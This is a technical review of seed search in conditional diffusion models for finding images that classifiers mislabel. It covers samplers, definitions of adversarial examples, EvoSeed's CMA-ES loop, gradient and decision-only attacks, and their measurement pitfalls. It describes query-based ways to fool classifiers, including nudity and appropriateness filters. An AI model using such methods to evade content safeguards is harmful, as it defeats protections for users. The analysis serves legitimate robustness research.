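# Searching the noise seeds of conditional diffusion models for images that classifiers misread

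## How a seed becomes an image, and what makes an image adversarial

A diffusion model is a generative model, a program that makes new images resembling those in its training data. It starts from an array of random numbers and removes noise from it step by step until an image remains. A conditional diffusion model also takes a class label, such as "volcano", or a line of text, which steers what the image shows. Here the array of random numbers is called the seed (z), the label or text is the condition (c), and the model is the generator (G), so the finished image is G(z, c). Programmers also use "seed" for the integer that initializes a random number generator, but in this report it always means the noise itself.

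Seed search looks for pictures that a separate image classifier, the target classifier F, mislabels. The searcher keeps the generator and the condition fixed, changes only the seed, and passes each new picture to F. The search succeeds if, for example, the condition is "volcano" and the picture looks like a volcano, but F labels it "parachute". This example comes from *Breaking Free* (Kotyan, Mao and colleagues, 2024), which presents a seed-search method called EvoSeed. The value of such a find depends on how firmly the seed determines the picture and on who decides that the label was wrong.

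### From noise to picture

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that most later models vary, usually called DDPM after the title. Their training procedure ruins pictures on purpose. It takes a training image x(0), with pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and mixes in an array n of Gaussian noise (independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1):

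x(t) = √a(t) · x(0) + √(1 − a(t)) · n

The step number t runs from 1 to 1,000, and a(t) falls from almost 1 to almost 0. With this noise schedule, the original image has a weight √a(t) of about 0.006 at the last step, so x(1,000) is effectively noise.

A neural network learns to predict the noise n from the mixture x(t) and the step number t. Each round of training draws an image, a step number and some noise, mixes them by the formula, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between n and the prediction, n̂. The formula gives x(t) directly for any t, so no image has to go through the thousand steps one at a time.

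A network that can predict the noise can also estimate the clean picture, because the formula rearranges to

x̂ = (x(t) − √(1 − a(t)) · n̂) / √a(t)

This estimate is poor when the noise is heavy. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best possible estimate for a set of small photographs approaches a blurry average of the whole dataset as the noise grows. So the sampler, the procedure that makes new pictures, moves in small steps. It sets x(1,000) = z, runs the network to get n̂, removes a little of the predicted noise, and repeats with the slightly cleaner array at the next lower t, so one picture takes 1,000 runs of the network. The sampler of Ho and colleagues also adds a little fresh noise at every step except the last.

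### When the seed and the condition fix the picture

That fresh noise is a nuisance for seed search. Two runs from the same z pick up different noise along the way and end in different pictures. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, removed the problem with a sampler now known as DDIM, which changes only the sampling step:

x(t−1) = √a(t−1) · x̂ + √(1 − a(t−1) − s²) · n̂ + s · n′

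The first term is the current estimate of the clean image. The second adds back the amount of predicted noise needed at step t−1, and the third adds fresh noise n′ with strength s. One choice of s recovers DDPM. The same trained network works for every s, because the training loss depends only on how image and noise are mixed at each t, not on the path from one t to the next.

With s = 0, nothing is random after z is drawn, so G(z, c) is a function, and the same seed and condition always give the same picture, apart from rounding differences between machines. To test how much of the picture the seed determines, Song and colleagues kept the seed and changed only the number of steps. Most of the high-level features stayed the same, and 20 steps often gave nearly the same picture as 1,000. They also ran the process backwards to turn each test image in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour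 photographs in ten classes, into a seed, then turned the seed back into an image. The mean squared error per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0001 with 1,000 steps each way and 0.014 with 10.

Dropping the noise does little harm to image quality. Quality is usually measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10 with 20 steps, Song and colleagues got an FID of 6.84 with s = 0 and 18.36 with DDPM's noise. With 1,000 steps they got 4.04 and 4.73, though a noisier DDPM setting did somewhat better than either, at 3.17. These results are from 2020 and used small models, but the initial noise still uniquely determines a DDIM image, and *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) starts from that fact.

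The generator in EvoSeed's CIFAR-10 experiments is a later design, EDM, by Karras and colleagues. They treat sampling as an ordinary differential equation, a rule that gives the direction and speed of change at every point, with the initial noise as the only source of randomness. In their preferred form the rule is

dx/dt = (x − D(x; t)) / t

where D is the network's estimate of the clean picture and t is now the noise level itself, running down from 80 to 0. A numerical solver follows the rule in finite steps. Theirs, Heun's method, takes a trial step, evaluates the rule again where it lands, and uses the average of the two directions. That gave an FID of 1.79 on class-conditional CIFAR-10 with 35 network runs per picture, a record at the time. The sampler is still in use. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) takes the same settings and feeds one fixed set of 1,000 starting arrays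 to several different denoisers in order to compare their pictures, which makes sense only because the start fixes the result. One detail of scale can confuse: EDM begins from noise with standard deviation 80, whereas EvoSeed draws z with standard deviation 1, so a seed coordinate of 1.3 corresponds to 104 in EDM's units.

With a noisy sampler, G(z, c) is a random picture, so F may misread it on one run and read it correctly on the next. The searcher would have to generate many pictures from each seed to estimate the *probability* that F misreads them. *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022) makes the same point in terms of codes, stating that stochastic sampling has no single latent space in which each point stands for a picture. Recording all the noise would make G a function again, but a function of a thousand arrays. For a 32 by 32 colour picture, that is about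 three million numbers, compared with 3,072 for the deterministic sampler.

### Conditions, guidance and the size of a seed

The condition c is an extra input to the network, which then predicts n̂(x, t, c) instead of n̂(x, t). In a class-conditional model, c comes from a fixed list of labels. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, and ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which most image classifiers train, has a thousand. In a text-to-image model, a language network turns the prompt into numbers, which the image network takes as c.

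Most text-to-image generators strengthen the condition with a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. Training drops the condition from a random share of the examples and puts an empty one, ∅, in its place. For text the empty condition can simply be a blank caption, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains. One network thereby learns to predict noise both with and without a condition, and at each sampling step the sampler exaggerates the difference:

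ñ = (1 + w) · n̂(x, t, c) − w · n̂(x, t, ∅)

With w = 0 this is the plain conditional model. Larger values strengthen the condition's effect on the picture. Ho and Salimans found that raising w made individual pictures better but less diverse, and *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes the same tradeoff.

They also give a toy example of guidance, with three clusters of points in the plane standing for three classes. As guidance grows, each class moves away from the other two and most of it crowds into a smaller region. If images behave the same way, strong guidance should avoid borderline cases and make misread seeds rarer, but this is a guess from a two-dimensional example. The guidance weight w is part of G, so changing it changes the image that a given seed produces.

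Classifier-free guidance is named in contrast to an older method, classifier guidance, in which each sampling step follows the gradient of a classifier's log probability for the label c. Ho and Salimans objected that such sampling resembles an adversarial attack on a classifier, so its good scores on classifier-based measures might come partly from fooling the classifiers those measures use. The same concern applies to seed search. Images meant to test classifiers are better generated without classifier gradients, and classifier-free guidance uses none.

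Some generators run the diffusion on pixels. Others, including the Stable Diffusion family of text-to-image models, run it in a latent space of smaller arrays. A separate network, trained beforehand, can compress images into these arrays, and it expands the final array into pixels once the diffusion is finished. The expansion adds no randomness, so G remains a function.

The seed has the same shape as the array on which the diffusion runs. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so its seed holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A 64 by 64 latent array with four channels needs a seed of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers. Stable Diffusion expands an array of that size into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which has 786,432 values, 48 times as many as the seed. Kotyan and colleagues searched seeds of up to 96 by 96 by 4, or 36,864 numbers.

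A search has to generate many images, so it helps to reduce the computation each one takes. Distillation does this by training a student network to reach in a few steps the result that a teacher network reaches in many. A deterministic teacher suits this well because it gives the student one image to match for each seed. An early paper on the idea, *Knowledge Distillation in Iterative Generative Models for Improved Sampling Speed* (2021), used a DDIM as its teacher. SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo, two distilled text-to-image models used in EvoSeed's example images, need one to four steps. With only one step, there is no intermediate step where noise could be added, so the seed and prompt again determine the image.

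### Three meanings of "adversarial"

An adversarial input is, loosely, one that a classifier gets wrong but a person would get right. The literature gives the term three exact meanings, which *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) writes as sets. All three require an oracle O that gives the true label, which in practice is human judgement. The classifier F assigns a confidence to each of K labels, and "F's label" below means the one with the highest confidence.

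An unrestricted adversarial example is any image x for which

F's label for x ≠ O(x)

There is no limit on how far x lies from any other image. It need not have an original at all.

A norm-bounded adversarial example (a "constrained" one in the terms of Collins and colleagues) starts from a real image x and adds a change δ, such that

size of δ ≤ r and F's label for x + δ ≠ O(x + δ)

for some small limit r. "Size" depends on the choice of norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L0 counts how many values changed. For the norm-bounded attacks in their comparison, Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, set an L∞ limit of 8/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. People rarely notice a change that small.

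A natural adversarial example is a real, unaltered image that F gets wrong, which makes it an ordinary test error. Collins and colleagues describe a classifier that relies on open water as a cue for "shark" and so misclassifies a shark lying on sand.

Under these definitions, every natural example is also norm-bounded, with δ = 0, and every norm-bounded example is also unrestricted. This differs slightly from common usage, where a norm-bounded attack generally means a change that makes the classifier misread an image it had read correctly.

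Seed search produces unrestricted adversarial examples. Kotyan and colleagues call theirs "natural adversarial samples", although they are generated pictures, not real photographs. EvoSeed caps how far each coordinate of the seed may move, but this cap (the search bound, epsilon) applies to the noise, so the resulting image is not norm-bounded. Two seeds within the bound of each other can give visibly different pictures, and neither picture has to resemble any real image pixel for pixel.

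The set notation leaves out a condition on which images O can label. If O returns a label for every possible array of pixels, television static can count as an adversarial example, because F and O would both have to label it and their labels could differ. Kotyan and colleagues follow a 2018 paper by Yang Song and others in restricting O to images that people see as realistic. This definition is better, though deciding what counts as "realistic" can be difficult.

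### Where the definitions strain

A diffusion model given the condition "husky" might generate an animal halfway between a husky and a wolf. Suppose the classifier F outputs "wolf", while six of ten people see a husky and four see a wolf. By majority vote, the image is an adversarial example, but few would call it a failure of the classifier, since four in ten people gave the same answer. The definition assumes that the oracle has a single answer, but people disagree about this image. One could exclude such images from the oracle's domain, or require that, say, nine in ten people agree before an image counts. Both fixes work, but they require people to look at the images.

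An image can count as misread even when the classifier has little confidence in any label. In the volcano example of Kotyan and colleagues from 2024, F's confidence was 0.02 in "parachute" and 0.0175 in "volcano". This meets the definition of a misreading because the wrong label ranked first, but no label had any real support. A rule that counts only the top label treats this image the same as one that F labels "parachute" with confidence 0.99.

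Pictures with two objects raise a different difficulty. Suppose the condition is "mushroom", the picture shows a mushroom with a frog beside it, and F outputs "frog". Whether F erred depends on what the oracle is asked. If it is asked for the main subject, it may answer "mushroom", which makes the picture adversarial. If it is asked which of the two labels describe something in the picture, both are true and F made no mistake. Collins and colleagues deliberately steer generation towards the overlap of two classes, reasoning that real test errors often contain elements of the class that the classifier wrongly reports. For pictures made that way, a label that names something visibly present should not count as an error without further argument.

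The last hard case matters most for seed search. The condition is "mushroom", but the generator produces an image of only a frog, and F outputs "frog". This is not an adversarial example under the definition, because the oracle and F give it the same label. But F's label differs from the condition, which is all an automatic search can compare it with.

### The condition in place of the oracle

No one can put a human judge inside a search loop that makes thousands of pictures. Seed search therefore replaces the oracle's label with the condition. The searcher would like to find a z such that

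F's label for G(z, c) ≠ O(G(z, c))

and in fact looks for a z such that

F's label for G(z, c) ≠ c

The two tests agree whenever O(G(z, c)) = c, meaning the generator drew what it was supposed to draw. Dai and colleagues make the replacement in their definition of an unrestricted example, which is a generated picture whose condition y differs from the classifier's label. They say in the text that people must still see y in the picture, but their formula omits this requirement.

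With "mushroom" as the condition, five things can happen.

| The picture shows | F's label | Adversarial by the definition | Counted as a success by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| mushroom | mushroom | no | no |
| mushroom | frog | yes | yes |
| frog | frog | no | yes |
| frog | mushroom | yes | no |
| frog | lizard | yes | yes |

The third row is a false find, and the fourth is a real error that the search misses. In the fifth row, both F and the generator are wrong, so it would be inaccurate to read the record of that run as "F mistook a mushroom for a lizard".

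The third row can matter even if the generator rarely draws the wrong thing, because the relevant rate is the share of such mistakes among the pictures the search finds. Suppose, for illustration, that a generator draws the right object in 990 of 1,000 pictures, and that F misreads 10 of those 990 but correctly labels all 10 of the generator's mistakes. The search criterion then flags 20 pictures, and half of them are the generator's mistakes. In an active search, the share could be higher or lower. The search tries to lower F's confidence in the condition, and one way to do that is to move to a seed whose picture no longer shows the condition. Kotyan and colleagues say they bounded their search for this reason, because searches over the whole seed space had mostly produced pictures that no one could associate with the condition. Even with the bound, they show an example in which the person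 in the picture is not of the gender that the prompt asked for.

Automatic tests of norm-bounded attacks also use a stand-in, which works well. They compare F's label for x + δ with the label that someone gave to x, assuming that so small a change cannot alter what the picture shows. The limit r is there largely to keep that assumption safe. Seed search has no such limit, so it loses that guarantee and relies instead on the generator producing what its condition specifies.

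With a text prompt, the searcher must also decide which label the prompt implies, because the classifier has no label such as "a photograph of a volcano at dusk". This is trivial for object names. It is harder for classifiers of nudity, ethnicity or whether an image is appropriate, because people may disagree about the true label even after a long look. Kotyan and colleagues tested all three kinds.

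### How papers score an attack

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a picture the target classifier misreads. In seed search, "misreads" nearly always means "labels differently from the condition", so the rate cannot distinguish the second row of the table from the third. Dai and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 with attacks built on generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. They said some of the counted successes were "flipped-label" pictures that actually showed the attacker's target class, and that their own diffusion method produces very few of these.

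A found image transfers when classifiers that were not used in the search also misread it. Transfer suggests that the error is not specific to one model, but an image can also appear to transfer because the diffusion model generated the wrong object. If the condition is "mushroom" and the image shows a frog, every good classifier will correctly label it "frog", and each of those labels will be counted as an error.

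FID compares whole sets of images and does not measure whether any single image matches its condition. It also depends on the reference set. The 2020 model of Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against its training images and 5.24 against the test images.

A white-box attack can use a model's weights and gradients to compute how to change the input, while a black-box attack can use only the model's outputs. (Collins and colleagues use "white-box" in another sense, for success against the same classifier that guided the attack.) EvoSeed is a black-box attack. It feeds in seeds, reads F's confidence in the condition, and searches thousands of dimensions using only that number.

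## How the search over seeds works

Two research groups were the first to search a generator's noise, before the diffusion models described above existed. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn noise into a picture in a single pass through one network. One group followed gradients and the other sampled at random, and diffusion searches still use both approaches.

### Searches on GANs

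A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that makes pictures and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used a type with a third network, an auxiliary classifier A, which helps the generator learn to draw a requested class. (The first author is Yang Song. Jiaming Song led the DDIM paper.) They requested a picture of one class c, such as the digit 3, and searched for noise z whose picture the target classifier F would give some other chosen label, such as 8. The search minimized

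−log F(chosen label) + λ₁ · average over i of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log A(c)

where F(·) and A(·) are the two classifiers' confidences for the picture G(z, c), and z⁰ is a random starting point. The first term falls as F becomes surer of the wrong label. The second costs nothing while each coordinate stays within ε of its starting value and then grows with the overshoot, so the bound is soft. The third penalizes pictures that A no longer recognizes as a 3. Song and colleagues hoped that A's errors would have little to do with F's. They set λ₂ to 100 for photographs of house numbers and faces but to 0 for handwritten digits, so the digit searches ran without this check.

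They bounded the search to get varied pictures, reasoning that without a bound every search for a given class might end at the same picture. The diffusion method EvoSeed bounds its search so that the picture still shows what the condition specifies.

The search ran gradient descent on z for 100 to 500 steps. If F still gave the right label at the end, the program drew a new z⁰ and tried again. The program therefore returned only pictures that F did not assign to the requested class, but people might not see that class in them either. To check, Song and colleagues asked five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to label each picture or choose "N/A" if it fitted no class. They took the majority vote as the true label. On real handwritten digits, this procedure gave the right label 99.6% of the time.

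One experiment produced 1,000 pictures of each digit against each of two classifiers with certified defences, which come with a proof that small pixel changes cannot alter the label on most images. The majority of the five workers saw the requested digit in 86.6% of the pictures for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. For the digit 1, this fell to 48.3% and 57.3%, so about half of the supposed misreadings of a 1 were not pictures of a 1. All five workers agreed on only about half of the pictures, with some variation between datasets.

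To measure transfer, Song and colleagues first discarded the pictures that people had rejected, so that the generator's mistakes would not be counted as transfer. On the remaining digits, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 92.7% for an ordinary network and from 95.8% to 77.1% for one certified classifier. These results are from 2018 and cover only small pictures, but few later studies checked labels this carefully.

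Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, started from a real picture x. They trained an extra network, an inverter, to turn x into a noise vector z′ from which their GAN would roughly reproduce x. They then looked for the point z̃ closest to z′ whose picture the classifier F labels differently from x. They set no fixed bound on the distance between z̃ and z′ because they were minimizing it.

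The simpler algorithm of Zhao and colleagues draws 5,000 random changes with lengths between 0 and 0.01, generates and classifies all the pictures, and keeps the closest one whose label differs. If none differs, it moves on to lengths between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. A second version starts with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it, which made it about four times as fast. Neither needs gradients, so they could attack a random forest (a vote among decision trees, which has no gradient) as well as a neural network. Over 100 test digits, the average distance was 1.24 for a random forest with 90% accuracy and 1.61 for a neural network with 99%. The simpler algorithm would need 161 rounds and about 805,000 pictures to reach 1.61. That is practical with 64 noise coordinates and a small GAN, but it would take a great deal of computation with a diffusion model.

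Zhao and colleagues ran a small pilot with people, using 20 digits and 13 responses per question. Participants judged that the found digits looked handwritten 88% of the time for the random forest and 71% for the neural network. They also judged which of two digits was closer to the original, but they weren't asked which digit they saw, so the pilot supports the realism of the pictures but not their labels. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a small change keeps the class, and that larger changes sometimes alter it. In photographs of churches, the search sometimes got the answer "tower" by turning a tree into a tower, which justified the change in F's answer.

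### EvoSeed's objective and loop

Kotyan, Mao and Vargas (2024), in *EvoSeed*, carry the search over to diffusion models. Write η for the change to the seed and F_c for the target classifier's confidence in the condition c. The problem is then to

minimize F_c(G(z + η, c)) over η, with |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i

With ε = 0.1, each coordinate of the seed can move by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. Kotyan and colleagues used 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in their quantitative experiments and 0.5 in their illustrations with larger generators.

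Unlike the 2018 objective, which targets a chosen wrong label, this one allows any label other than c. It also uses a hard bound and has no auxiliary classifier to check the picture.

The program runs as follows.

1. Draw a seed z from the Gaussian distribution.
2. Have the optimizer propose a population of changes η, and cut back to the limit any coordinate that exceeds it.
3. Generate the picture G(z + η, c) for each proposal.
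4. Run F on each picture. If the top label is not c, return that picture and stop.
5. If F gave the label c to all of them, pass its confidences in c to the optimizer, which updates itself and proposes the next population.
6. Give up after 100 populations, or "generations".

The loop stops at the first misreading, so it tends to return pictures that F only just misreads. It does not continue searching for a lower confidence in c or a higher confidence in the wrong label. The volcano that F labelled "parachute" with a confidence of 0.02 is an expected result of this rule.

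The loop also never runs F on the unchanged picture G(z, c). In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the four target classifiers agreed with the condition on 92% to 97% of ordinary generated pictures, so they would have misread the pictures from roughly 3% to 8% of starting seeds without any search. An attack success rate computed from this loop includes these seeds.

The text accompanying the published pseudocode makes clear that the limit (−ε, ε) applies to the change η. The pseudocode itself could mislead anyone reimplementing the method, because one line centres the optimizer on z and gives it the bounds (−ε, ε). Read literally, that line would restrict the seed's coordinates to that range.

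For comparison, Kotyan and colleagues also ran RandSeed, a random search with the same number of attempts as EvoSeed, but without using the classifier's confidence. RandSeed draws every coordinate of η uniformly between −ε and ε and stops at the first image the classifier misreads. Any advantage of EvoSeed over RandSeed should therefore come from the optimizer and the slight difference in how the two methods draw their proposals.

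### How CMA-ES learns from the scores

The optimizer is the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES. It is a general method for minimizing a function when one can evaluate the function at any point but knows nothing else about it. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes its state in terms of a centre m, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C. In each generation it draws λ points

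x_k = m + σ · (a Gaussian draw with covariance C)

and evaluates them all. It then sorts them from best to worst, and the new centre is a weighted average of the best ones, typically the better half, with the most weight on the first. Here "best" means the lowest confidence in c.

The matrix C determines the shape of the cloud of points. Take a search with only two coordinates. At the start C is the identity matrix and the cloud is round. Suppose that F's confidence falls only when both coordinates increase together. The best points then lie towards the upper right, so the centre moves that way, and the update also stretches the cloud into an ellipse along that diagonal, so that later generations try more points in the direction that helped. In its basic form the update is

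C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ) · C + c₁ · (recent path of the centre) + c_μ · (spread of the best points)

where the last two terms stand for matrices built from those directions, and c₁ and c_μ are learning rates. A separate rule adjusts σ. Selection depends only on the order of the points, so a confidence that falls from 0.999 to 0.998 is as useful as one that falls from 0.9 to 0.5, provided that the ranking is the same. This suits classifiers, which often start out almost certain.

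With few coordinates, CMA-ES learns a useful shape quickly. A seed has thousands. *The Modular CMA-ES* and other recent work still use a default population of 4 + 3 ln n, rounded down, for n coordinates, as *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) sets out, and Kotyan and colleagues use the same rule. For a CIFAR-10 seed with n = 3,072 that gives 28. The learning rates fall roughly with the square of n, according to the default formulas in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy for Low Effective Dimensionality* (2024):

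c₁ = 2 / ((n + 1.3)² + μ_eff)

c_μ = 2(μ_eff − 2 + 1/μ_eff) / ((n + 2)² + μ_eff)

Here μ_eff, which measures how evenly the weights are spread over the best points, is about 8 for a population of 28. The two rates add up to 3% or 4% per generation for n = 10, but only about 1.5 parts in a million for n = 3,072. At the lower rate, the original round shape still has more than 99.9% of the weight in C after 100 generations, and replacing most of it would take hundreds of thousands of generations.

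If EvoSeed ran with these defaults, as its description of a "vanilla" CMA-ES suggests, the part of the algorithm that learns which directions help had almost no effect. The search would have progressed by moving the centre towards the better proposals. That can still work, since an average of several good proposals tends to keep what they have in common. A much simpler method, with C fixed at the identity, should then do about as well with the same number of pictures. This is a prediction from the default settings, and a direct comparison would be easy to run.

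The starting step size is also odd. Kotyan and colleagues set σ = 1 and then clip each coordinate of the change to ±ε. With ε = 0.1, about 92% of the coordinates in the first generation land exactly on +0.1 or −0.1, because that share of draws from a standard bell curve falls outside the limits. The proposals are therefore mostly near corners of the permitted box, whereas RandSeed's are spread through its interior. EvoSeed's proposals are on average about 1.7 times as far from the starting seed as RandSeed's, which might give EvoSeed an advantage even before any learning takes place.

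### What a search costs

With 28 proposals per generation and 100 generations, a search on CIFAR-10 makes at most 2,800 pictures and runs F once on each. That is too few to try changing each of the seed's 3,072 coordinates separately. If each picture takes 35 runs of the diffusion network, as in EDM's recommended setting for CIFAR-10, a full search takes 98,000 runs. An experiment with a thousand starting seeds could need up to 2.8 million pictures, though early stops reduce the total.

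Larger seeds hardly change the number of pictures, because the population grows only with the logarithm of n, the seed's dimension. The covariance matrix grows much faster, because it has n² entries.

| Seed | Coordinates | Population | Most pictures in 100 generations | Entries in C | Size of C at 8 bytes an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 28 | 2,800 | 9.4 million | 0.08 GB |
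| 64 × 64 × 4 | 16,384 | 33 | 3,300 | 268 million | 2.1 GB |
| 96 × 96 × 4 | 36,864 | 35 | 3,500 | 1.36 billion | 10.9 GB |
| 128 × 128 × 4 | 65,536 | 37 | 3,700 | 4.29 billion | 34.4 GB |

Kotyan and colleagues give the third row as their practical limit, saying that CMA-ES takes an infeasible amount of time on anything larger. To draw points with covariance C, the standard algorithm must also split the matrix into its principal directions, which takes work that grows roughly as n³. Going from the first row to the third multiplies n by 12, the storage by 144 and the work of each split by about 1,700. A latent diffusion model that compresses each side of a picture by a factor of eight, as Stable Diffusion does, would need the fourth row for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

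This limit comes from the optimizer, not the generator. If C barely moves from the identity in 100 generations, storing its 1.36 billion entries wastes memory, and a version that keeps only a diagonal, or no matrix, could handle far larger seeds. *The Modular CMA-ES* offers replacements for the standard covariance update, with the warning that they change the geometry of the search.

The generator and the classifier also need memory on the graphics processor. The CIFAR-10 generator used 0.92 GiB for one picture and 13.16 GiB for a whole population at once. SDXL-Turbo used 9.30 and 50.58 GiB, and ViT-L/14, one of the larger classifiers, used 3.51 and 48.49 GiB. Kotyan and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 experiments on a card with 24 GiB and the text-to-image ones on a card with 80 GiB. Someone with less memory could process the population in smaller batches, which would be slower but give the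 same result.

The searcher must also be able to set every number in the seed. This usually means running the generator on their own hardware, so "black-box" describes the access to F more than the access to G.

### Following gradients back through the sampler

A searcher who has the weights of both models can use gradients, as Song and colleagues did with their GAN. From one gradient evaluation, the searcher can learn how the confidence in c would respond to a small change in each of the seed's coordinates. Without gradients, collecting this information would take thousands of separate trials.

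With a diffusion model the gradient has to pass back through every sampling step. If the sampler turns x(T) = z into x(T−1), and so on down to the finished picture x(0), the chain rule gives

change in F_c per change in z = (∂F_c/∂x(0)) · (∂x(0)/∂x(1)) · … · (∂x(T−1)/∂x(T))

To compute each factor, the program needs the intermediate values that the network calculated at that step. A program that only generates images can discard these values as it goes, but one that calculates a gradient normally keeps them until the backward pass, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. If one run of the network produces 2 GB of these values, for example, 50 steps need 100 GB.

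A standard remedy is checkpointing, in which the program saves only the arrays x(t) and recalculates everything else one step at a time as it works backward. For 50 steps and a seed of 16,384 numbers, the saved arrays take about 3 MB. Checkpointing requires roughly one additional run of the network for each step.

Checkpointing saves memory but does not improve the gradient. Each factor in the product stretches some directions and shrinks others, and these effects can compound over many steps. A direction that every step stretches by 20% grows about 9,000-fold over 50 steps, and one that every step shrinks by 20% falls to about a seventy-thousandth of its size. Real samplers are not this uniform, but a few directions can still dominate a long product, and rounding errors grow along with it. Even an accurate gradient describes only the effect of a very small change in z, and a larger change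 can alter the picture's composition. The searcher therefore has to take small steps and repeat the whole calculation for each one.

Few-step generators reduce all of these problems. With four steps, the same 20% stretch per step compounds to only about a factor of two. With one step, the calculation is much like the GAN search of 2018, but with a far larger network.

Several published methods already optimize the starting noise by gradient, mostly to improve pictures. DOODL (Bram Wallace and others, 2023) uses a reversible sampler, so the backward pass can reconstruct each earlier array from the later one and memory doesn't grow with the number of steps. ReNO (Luca Eyring and others, 2024) works on one-step text-to-image models and adjusts the noise to raise the picture's scores from models of human preference. It also penalizes noise whose overall length would be unusual for a Gaussian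 draw. A seed search could use the same techniques to lower F's confidence in c. SAGE, a method for finding a generator's own mistakes, also uses gradients with respect to the noise.

With gradients, a seed search would probably need to generate far fewer pictures. The GAN searches took at most 500 steps per attempt, while EvoSeed generated up to 2,800 pictures. However, each gradient step takes several times as much computation as generating one picture, and the GAN searches were on digits, which are an easier case. Gradient search also does not work on a classifier that the searcher can only query, unless pictures found by attacking a substitute classifier happen to fool the original too.

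### Searching with accept-or-reject answers

EvoSeed does not need F's gradients, but it does need F's confidence. Many deployed systems return only a decision, such as "allowed" or "blocked". With these one-bit answers, every proposal in EvoSeed's population gets the same score until one succeeds and the search ends. CMA-ES therefore cannot rank the proposals, and its centre moves at random.

One way around this is to keep making fresh draws until F gives a picture a label that differs from the condition. At the CIFAR-10 agreement rates given above, this would take between 13 and 29 draws on average, far below EvoSeed's maximum of 2,800, and it needs no confidences. But EvoSeed's bound restricts the search to the area around one particular seed, and fresh draws do not show whether a misread picture lies there. They also take much longer to find an error when errors are rare. At one misreading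 in 100,000 pictures, the average search would take 100,000 draws.

Another way is to have the search rank a different quantity. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (2026) applies CMA-ES to accept-or-reject classifiers to find the smallest pixel change to a real image that alters its label. The optimizer can compare the sizes of these changes even when it cannot rank the classifier's answers. However, the method produces a conventional small perturbation and does not use a generator.

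Wang and Cullina, in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, a workshop paper from 2026, combine accept-or-reject answers with a diffusion model. Their method, AdvDiffEdit, starts from a real picture and compresses it into a latent array z₀. It then adds noise n up to a fraction t of the way through the noise schedule,

z(t) = α(t) · z₀ + σ(t) · n

and searches over n. (Here α and σ are the weights of the picture and the noise.) At t = 1 almost nothing of the original picture would remain, and this would be seed search in the sense used so far. The method stays well below that, with t no higher than 0.6, so the original picture constrains the result along with the text prompt, if there is one.

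At a given t, the program draws up to 50 noise arrays. Running the full sampler for each would be slow, so it runs the network once per array to compute x̂, the estimate of the clean picture, then decodes and classifies that estimate. The program refines the first array whose estimate changes the classifier's decision by trying small random steps from it in both directions. It keeps a step only if the decision stays changed and the estimated picture moves closer to the original. The search can use this distance to measure improvement, since the classifier's output shows only whether the decision has changed.

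Next, the program runs the full sampler from the refined noise and classifies the finished image. Full denoising can undo the change that appeared in the quick estimate. If it does, the program makes another pass with a lower t, where fewer denoising steps remain and the estimate should be closer to the final result. If the search found no noise array that worked, the program raises t and weakens the guidance from the prompt.

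The shortcut depends on starting from a partly noised picture. From pure noise, a many-step model's first estimate would be the blur mentioned earlier, and F's decision about it would be a poor guide to F's decision about the finished picture. A one-step generator's first output is the finished picture, so the same kind of search should be easier to apply to it.

Wang and Cullina tested AdvDiffEdit on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Against ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, it changed the label in 96.8% of cases, using about 1,000 queries and 24.1 seconds per picture. Two older decision-only attacks that alter pixels directly had slightly lower success rates: 93.0% for Boundary Attack with 20,000 queries, and 92.0% for HopSkipJump with 5,000. On three other classifiers that were not used in the search, AdvDiffEdit's pictures caused errors 59.5% of the time on average, compared with 8.2%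 for Boundary Attack and 7.1% for HopSkipJump.

Wang and Cullina report an FID of 68.2 for the method's pictures, against 126.0 for Boundary Attack and 115.0 for HopSkipJump, so as a set they look more like the original photographs. But each picture is farther from its own original on LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to estimate how different two pictures look. The method scores 0.144, against 0.052 and 0.043 for the other two. Both results fit a method that changes content without adding the grainy noise of pixel attacks.

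Without refinement, the success rate was 5.6% with t capped at 0.3, 35.5% at 0.4, 75.4% at 0.5 and 97.3% at 0.6. The default search starts at 0.3, so it must usually raise t before it succeeds, even though Wang and Cullina describe the schedule as going from coarse edits to fine ones. They capped t at 0.6 to avoid changing too much of what the picture shows. But they report no labelling by people, and they count a success whenever F's prediction differs from the original photograph's label. The added noise at higher t gives the generator more room to redraw the object itself, so an unknown part of the increase in success could come from pictures whose true label has changed.

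## What the experiments on seed search found

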